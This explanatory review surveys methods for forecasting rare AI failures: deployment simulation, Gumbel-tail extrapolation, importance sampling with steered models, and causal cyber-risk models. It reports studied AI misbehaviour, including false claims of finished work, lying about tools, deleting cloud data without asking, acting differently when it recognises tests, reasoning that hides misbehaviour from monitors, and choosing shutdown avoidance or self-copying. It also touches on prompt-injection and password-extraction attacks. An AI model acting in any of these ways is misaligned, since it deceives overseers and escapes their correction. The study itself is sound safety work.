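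OpenAI gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5 for its forecasts across the releases. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, using the previous model's rates as the forecast is about as accurate as the simulation. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for either method, and a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. The correlations are high mainly because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every model.

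The conformal method can turn the published errors into an interval. Of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, 19 were within a factor of about 3.5 of the observed rate. A new forecast of 20 per 100,000 would therefore get a 90% interval of about 6 to 70. A 95% interval has to be based on the largest error, so it runs from about 1 to more than 400. Both intervals assume that the new forecast resembles those 20, which all came from one model and one version of the simulation.

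### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Let A be the failure rate in the original forecast (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations), B the rate in the second simulation, and C the rate in real use. Then

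A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The model and the environment are the same in A and B, so A/B measures the effect of the changed conversations. B/C measures the effect of the environment, because B and C share the same model and kind of conversation. The forecast can be exactly right by accident if the two effects cancel out, for example if the changed conversations double the estimate and the environment halves it.

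The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Since the errors multiply, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers mainly suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed the difference.

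This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and a release that changes what people do with the assistant could make the conversations the larger source of error.

Conversations also change while a model is deployed. In the typical category, failure rates varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although an unknown part of this variation came from updates to the model's standing instructions. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover seasonal variation, but now think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

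The full decomposition needs conversations with the new model, so it comes too late to correct the forecast. A developer can measure the environment's part earlier, though, by simulating the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rates. It can then correct the forecast for the new model:

corrected forecast = current model's real rate × (new model's simulated rate/current model's simulated rate)

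For harassment, the simulation gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to its simulated rate gives a corrected forecast of 54.4, much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 63.4. Across all nine categories with challenging prompts, this correction reduces the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25. Nine categories from one release are too few to establish that the correction would help next time, and it works only if the environment affects both models equally.

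### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent's environment is much harder to reproduce. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could draw on four things:

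- the original record of the task, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them. The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use.

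A score near 50% means that this judge couldn't tell the difference, but a better judge might. The original record is most useful when the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model takes different actions, the simulator has to generate more of the results without the record, and the new model's behaviour is most likely to have changed in those cases.

Realistic failures matter as much as realistic successes, because unexpected tool errors often lead models to misbehave. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues adds that such errors also prompt models to mention being tested, and thinks this is why models mention it less often in simulations without simulated tools than in real use.

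### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

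In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand replies from one in a hundred thousand, but not to tell whether a new model will fail twice as often as the old one.

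The predictions were least accurate for agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools or works over several steps. Six categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, had multiplicative errors about 37 times larger than the rest. Two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, which left few opportunities for this kind of failure. The comparison also used ChatGPT conversations, where agentic work is less common than in Codex, so it doesn't show how large the errors would be for a dedicated coding agent.

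External evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a confident wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. They warn that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than rare and dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.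 Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this can't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

An outside group could repeat these simulations, but it would still need OpenAI's private data to check a forecast against ChatGPT's real failure rates. All the validation results described so far come from OpenAI's own researchers.

### What the forecasts leave out

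The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, which makes the two failure rates comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If it labels 20 replies per 100,000 as failures both before and after release, the forecast would look perfect even if the true rate were 12.5 both times. The comparison tests whether the developer can predict the grader's labels, and people must check those labels separately to find out whether they are right.

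To detect misaligned behaviour, the grader relies heavily on the model's written reasoning. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning but misbehaves as often as before, the measured rate could fall both in simulation and in use, so the forecast would still match the measured outcome.

The simulation also stops after one reply, so it misses users who push back, follow bad advice or gradually steer the model into misbehaving in later messages. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their predictions, but they were predicting the failure rate per reply. A company that wants to know how many users will be harmed over a long conversation would need a different forecast.

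The forecasts don't cover the traffic that the study excluded, such as conversations from business accounts or with attached files. Old conversations also can't contain requests that only make sense with the new model. If a company gives its assistant access to customers' bank accounts for the first time, last month's conversations won't include anyone asking it to pay a bill. The company would need to write tests for that feature or run a small trial release to collect the first real examples.

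Very rare failures are also out of reach. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

### Later forecasts and whether anyone checked them

OpenAI has since published forecasts in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety testing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about 40%. It also predicted about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed work. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

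These predictions compare one simulation with another, which removes any error in the environment that affects both models equally. OpenAI called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. The card reports four significant changes, but if OpenAI tested about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, chance alone could produce up to two on average.

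The card also tests the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To judge whether such errors could be luck, OpenAI calculates how far apart two measurements of the same rate would usually be. If the simulation produces k₁ flagged replies and real use produces k₂, then about 90% of the time the two rates should differ by a factor of no more than

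e^(1.645/√k), where 1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂

The limit is about 2.1 with 10 flagged replies in each and about 1.3 with 100. Most errors for disallowed content were within the limit, but several for misaligned behaviour were outside it, so the simulated environment still distorts some of those rates.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the new measurements. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them alongside the new ones on a sample of real conversations.

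The GPT-5.6 card partly checks a forecast for coding agents. In simulations of work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports seeing increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's real internal use. But some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the older model's traffic.

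OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in 54,218 internal coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, so a monitor reading it may have missed more of Astra's failures than of Sol's. The card's section on deployment simulation doesn't compare Sol's forecast rates in ChatGPT with the rates after its release.

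## Can a forecast reach failures too rare to appear in testing?

Deployment simulation counts failures, so it can't measure those too rare to occur in its sample. To forecast them, evaluators need a measurement that is informative even when the model passes every test. One option is to measure how close the model came to failing on each query.

### Elicitation probability

Because a model's answers are sampled, the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. The elicitation probability, p, is the probability that a sampled answer to one fixed query shows the target behaviour. A query with p = 0.01 is a warning even if the one answer that evaluators saw was harmless.

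*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast risk in deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a large deployment will probably include riskier queries than a small test did, so the paper forecasts how fast the highest p grows with the number of queries.

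They first convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line can extend to any score without implying a probability above 1.

### Extending the line

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, and call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

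log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Substituting this into the line gives

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the forecast probability is p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The researchers find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents the riskiest query in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the riskiest in 100.

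Suppose the highest p is 0.0001 in 100 queries and 0.01 in 1,000. A line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −11.98, and gives these forecasts:

| Queries | Highest p | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.1 | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.32 | 1.15 | −0.14 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −log p. If the company had extended a line through log p instead, it would have forecast a probability of 1 for 10,000 queries and 100 for 100,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

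The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest p in 1,000 queries had been 0.003, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.10 instead of 0.32. If it had been 0.03, the forecast would be 0.60.

### What the line can forecast

Worst-query risk is the highest p among n queries. In the example, it is 0.1 for 10,000 queries. It matters most when someone might send the same query many times.

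Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold. The line in the example reaches p = 0.5 at about 540,000 queries, so about one query in 540,000 would produce the behaviour more often than not.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure, adapted to queries with different failure probabilities. Aggregate risk can be high even if every p is low.

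For the line in the example, the average p over all queries is about 0.00006, so the aggregate risk for 10,000 queries is about 44%. The riskiest 0.1% of queries would cause about four fifths of the expected failures. That part of the line lies beyond the test data, so most of this forecast relies on extrapolation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To study misuse, they had a model without refusal training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate these directly from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked each for the keyword.

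Researchers studying misaligned actions wrote about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. They then measured how likely the model was to choose the worse of two options in questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The researchers compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so that thousands of harmless queries influence the forecast for the riskiest ones. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into multiplicative errors, where 1 is a perfect forecast:

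| Behaviour and measure | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harmful answer, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Fixed harmful answer, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Harmful keyword, behaviour frequency | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Sampled answers, worst-query risk | 1.5 | not available |
| Sampled answers, behaviour frequency | 5.8 | not available |
| Misaligned choice, worst-query risk | 1.1 | 1.3 |
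| Misaligned choice, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

For the fixed harmful answers, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 47 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of more than 1,000. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time.

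Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error in worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 to about 20. Luck in choosing the test queries also contributed to the errors. When Jones and colleagues averaged behaviour-frequency forecasts from many random test sets, the error fell from a factor of 6.3 to 2.4, but a company with a single test set can't average this way.

The forecasts from sampled answers look much better, partly because many of the highest probabilities were closer to 1, which limits how far off a forecast can be. These forecasts also extended to only 10,000 queries. They were still useful, with an error of 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query had a p above 0.5 but a later one did.

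The results for misaligned actions come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad option there may not act that way when it has real tools. Developers most need a forecast when no test query has reached p = 0.5. In that case, the worst-query error was about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline.

### Importance sampling

Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries takes a million answers, and 100 are still too few to estimate a query's failure probability well if it is far below 0.01. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by sampling from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

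Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to open models. They make an unsafe version of the model under test, draw k answers x₁ to xₖ from it, and estimate p as

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if the grader labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and U is the probability that the unsafe version would. The ratio P/U gives less weight to answers that the unsafe version writes more often than the original model does.

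Suppose one harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the unsafe version. Each time the unsafe version gives that answer, it counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a failure. In 500 answers, the unsafe version gives it about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. Sampling the original model 500 times would have only about a 5% chance of producing that answer at all.

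In this example, direct sampling would need about 1,000 times as many answers to be equally precise. The reduction was smaller in practice because a model can write many different harmful answers, and their weights vary. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 answers.

They made the unsafe version with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They found the signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removed it, which made refusals less likely. Removing too much makes the unsafe version write answers that the original model almost never would, and these contribute little to the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two models' word probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first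 few words, and chose the settings they expected to give the most precise estimates.

A poor choice of unsafe version can produce estimates that are usually too low and occasionally far too high. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, but the unsafe version writes it with probability 0.00001. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version has a 99.5% chance of missing it. If it does appear, its weight of 10 adds 10/500 = 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true probability. A harmless answer that the grader flags by mistake can cause a similar jump if the original model writes it more often than the unsafe version does.

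The comparison with direct sampling is also limited, because Angell and colleagues used 10,000 direct samples per query as their reference and left out queries for which none of these samples contained a harmful answer. The lowest possible reference value was therefore one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high for a query with a true p of one in a million. They also report estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could check.

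Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 plainly worded harmful requests when only their single most likely answer was counted. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Some of this increase could be grader error, since a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

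Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated p from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

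Importance sampling could measure p for each query, and the Gumbel-tail line could then extend the results to more queries. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination but did not test it. Steering requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Provoking many severe failures in agents may itself be dangerous, so the unsafe version would have to run in a well-isolated environment.

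### When a rare input causes the failure

A model may fail reliably, but only on inputs that hardly anyone sends. Sampling more answers to common queries won't find such failures, so evaluators have to search over inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small models that always choose their most likely next word. They found that importance sampling over inputs was more accurate than extrapolation from the model's internal signals, and that both beat random sampling.

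The search can still miss the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Searching over inputs often found none that produced the output, so the estimated probability was exactly zero.

Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a sample of the model's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target word, generates variations of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of six steps, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The variations come from an approximate model of the internal states, so some may not correspond to any input a user could send.

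The best estimator depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally, the new method did best on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Parulekar and Liu tested only one-word outputs, so their results don't establish that either method would work for a large assistant that writes whole answers.

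### Why a forecast can be far too low

In the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail method overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the opposite on toxic prompts from WildChat. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested.

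They divide the error into parts, one of which is random noise from the choice of test queries. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this noise raises the forecast on average, which may help explain the overestimates in the misuse tests.

Another part comes from the shape of the tail, the distribution of the highest scores. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line at large n, and too high if they level off. A bend may be visible in the ten highest scores, but it could also begin beyond them.

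The greatest danger comes from rare kinds of query that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one session in 5,000 includes a document with hidden instructions, and the company's assistant obeys them half the time. A test of 1,000 sessions has an 82% chance of including no such document. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary sessions, and the fitted line could look straight. But 100,000 real sessions would include about 20 of these documents and produce about 10 failures. More careful statistical analysis of the same 1,000 sessions can't reveal this risk. The company would have to think of hidden instructions and test for them separately, or run a much larger test.

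### Training models to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

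A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, training a model to reduce forecast error, without further protection, cut the average squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a query's risk score.

This version was tested in two settings designed to make the original forecast fail. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks that the small test set usually missed. This training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training only to reduce risk. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the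 same as from simply training the agent to perform better.

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 8 times smaller. The main version also greatly reduced the risk itself, so the forecast improved partly because the scores moved closer together. In a harder version of the password game, the gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this narrowing.

They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, and most of that gain remained after the adjustment. On the toxic prompts, forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets. But every set contained at least one prompt that became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about 10.

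This kind of training could hide other failures. The password score is based on only the first word-piece of the reply, so a model could improve its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the password came only after the first word-piece, and the trained model revealed it in none. This is good evidence that the training didn't just delay the password, but the check didn't cover unrelated failures, such as lying or misusing tools.

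A broken model can also get a good risk score. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the models stopped producing normal replies because the part of training meant to preserve their behaviour was applied at the wrong point. The researchers corrected this, but the risk score alone would not have revealed it. They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

If a model can recognise tests, training might make its failures predictable in test conversations while leaving them unchanged in real ones. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not test for this effect, so a developer would need to repeat the check on conversations that the model can't distinguish from real use.

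### Changes in users and queries

In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the queries about a topic from the same instructions, and Jones and colleagues divided them at random between test and deployment. Real deployments rarely match their tests so closely, so a company would probably get lower accuracy than the study measured.

Even a small mismatch can matter, because the forecast depends on the rarest queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ greatly in their highest scores. When they fitted the line only to the mildest kind of password attack and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with samples of both kinds corrected most of the error, but a company has no samples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

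Related queries can also distort the forecast. If the company writes 1,000 test queries from 100 templates, the ten highest scores may all come from one template. The line then describes how much p varies between versions of that template, not how risk grows as customers bring new tasks. Splitting the queries at random won't expose the problem, because versions of the same template will appear on both sides. Angell and colleagues split their reworded requests at random and used one part to predict the worst query in another, so their good results don't show how well the method handles new kinds of request.

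The method also assumes that users don't learn from the model's answers. An attacker who finds a query with p = 0.01 can send it 100 times and have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker finds the query with p = 0.32 from the earlier example and publishes it, 1,000 people might copy it and get about 320 harmful answers. On the line, that query is the worst in 100,000, so the forecast doesn't account for its sudden popularity. For deliberate misuse, a company therefore also needs people who search for attacks, although they may miss some attacks and find others that no real user would try.

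Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest p after release and updating the forecast. The company could open its assistant to a limited group, score the first 10,000 real queries, and compare the highest p with the forecast of 0.1 before admitting more users. Even if the line were exactly right, the highest p among 10,000 independent queries would vary by chance, falling between about 0.04 and 0.39 nine times out of ten. A highest p of 0.3 would therefore be no reason to reject the forecast, but 0.8 would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

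## How does a capability score become a probability of harm?

Deployment simulation and the Gumbel-tail method both predict what a model will write or do. Harm from misuse also depends on what people do with the model's output. An assistant may explain how to break into a company's network, but this leads to harm only if an attacker follows the explanation, gets past the company's defences and steals or damages something. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

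A causal risk model lists the steps between a capability and the damage and assigns a number to each. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities.

### Capability levels

Before building such a model, evaluators need to summarise what the AI system can do. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a simple method. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and calculate the success rate at each difficulty level. The capability level is the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%.

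Suppose the company's assistant succeeds in 98%, 80%, 35%, 12% and 2% of attempts at difficulty levels 1 to 5. A threshold of 10% puts it at level 4, while a threshold of 50% puts it at level 2. A low threshold makes sense when attackers can keep trying, because ten independent attempts at 12% give a 72% chance of at least one success. A higher threshold suits attacks in which the first failure would alert the defenders.

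Whether level 4 is dangerous depends on what an attack requires. Irregular leaves this to separate threat modelling, in which analysts list the combinations of capabilities that would make an attack possible. A system poses a risk of that attack if it has every capability in at least one combination. For example, a model that can only write deceptive emails could not attack a large corporate network by itself, but it might if it also had basic skills in exploiting software and moving between computers.

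This method gives a yes or no for each threat, without estimating how many people would attempt the attack or how much damage they would do.

### Estimating a single step

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to connect benchmark scores to probabilities by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one step of one scenario, in which criminals have tricked their way into a large company's systems and now need working malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without a language model at 25%.

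The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that its creators ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The researchers picked five, with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts to suppose it was the hardest one a language model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

The experts estimated 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else about the attack changed, the expected damage would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as high in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high in the second.

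These figures come from a small study in which only seven experts answered every question. The researchers excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, and *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. That gap is larger than the 5 to 10 points by which the experts thought existing models raised the criminals' chances.

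### The whole chain

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to complete attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs who send false invoices to state espionage. Each model has the same basic form:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

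The researchers first estimated these factors for a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They used police and government reports, security companies' figures, and past cases. A security expert reviewed each baseline.

They then divided the probability of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model does, so the overall probability is a product:

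P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

The probability of each step after the first is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps. Multiplying unconditional probabilities would usually underestimate the overall probability, because attackers skilled enough to complete one step are more likely than average to complete the next.

Experts then estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on Cybench or on BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The result is a table with one column for each level of capability. When a new model comes out, an evaluator runs the benchmark, finds the matching column and recalculates the expected harm. The increase over the baseline is the uplift from access to the AI system.

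### An example with single values

Suppose the company wants to know how much its assistant could increase invoice fraud, in which criminals trick firms into paying false bills. All the numbers are invented. Without AI, 10% of attempts convince an employee, 20% of those get payment approval, and the bank fails to stop 50% of approved payments. An attempt's probability of success is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. Experts think that a model with the assistant's benchmark scores would convince 15% of employees and leave the other two steps unchanged, which raises the probability to 1.5%.

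| Factor | Without AI | With the assistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per criminal per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Loss per success | €50,000 | €55,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected annual loss | €10 million | €29.7 million | 2.97 |

No single factor doubles, but together they nearly triple the loss. Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the ratios, which add up when the ratios multiply. Attempts per criminal and the success rate each account for 37% of the increase, the number of criminals for 17% and the loss per success for 9%. Limiting how many messages each criminal can send would therefore address more of the increase than discouraging new criminals.

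The €19.7 million increase assumes that every criminal can use the assistant without restrictions. The SaferAI study makes the same assumption, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards, but it suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. If there were a 30% chance that criminals could get unrestricted access, the expected loss would be 0.7 × €10 million + 0.3 × €29.7 million, or €15.9 million.

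The baseline for a release decision should also include any AI models that criminals can already use. If other companies' models have already raised the loss to €27 million, releasing the assistant adds €2.7 million, not €19.7 million. The study compares AI with no AI, so its uplift figures don't directly measure the effect of releasing one more model.

### The same example with ranges

The figure of 1,200 criminals is uncertain, so the experts in the SaferAI study gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The researchers fitted a distribution to these answers for each factor, then combined the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the distributions many times.

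One draw for the invoice example might give 900 criminals, 45 attempts each, a success rate of 0.8% and a loss of €70,000 per success, for a total of about €22.7 million. After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the totals and takes the 500th and the 9,500th as the ends of a 90% interval.

Suppose the experts are 90% sure that the numbers of criminals and attempts and the loss per success are each within a factor of 2 of their best guesses, and that the success rate is within a factor of 3. If each uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results can be calculated exactly:

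| Assumption about the errors | 90% interval | Mean | Chance that expected annual loss is over €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | €5.8 million to €151 million | €48 million | 11% |
| All high or low together | €1.2 million to €713 million | €192 million | 26% |

Both means are well above the €29.7 million calculated from the single values because the distribution has a long upper tail. A company that multiplies best guesses will therefore underestimate the expected loss.

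The second row matters because the errors are probably correlated. If the experts underestimate how well the assistant writes persuasive messages, they will underestimate both the success rate and the number of people it attracts to fraud. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models nevertheless treat their inputs as independent. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and nobody has the data to estimate so many correlations. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on each other, as a flexible way to represent these correlations, but the analyst still has to decide how strong the correlations are.

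Murray and colleagues preserve some of the correlation by taking all the values in a draw from the same expert. An expert who thinks AI will help attackers in every way then produces very high totals, and a sceptic produces very low ones. Averaging the experts' estimates first would hide this spread.

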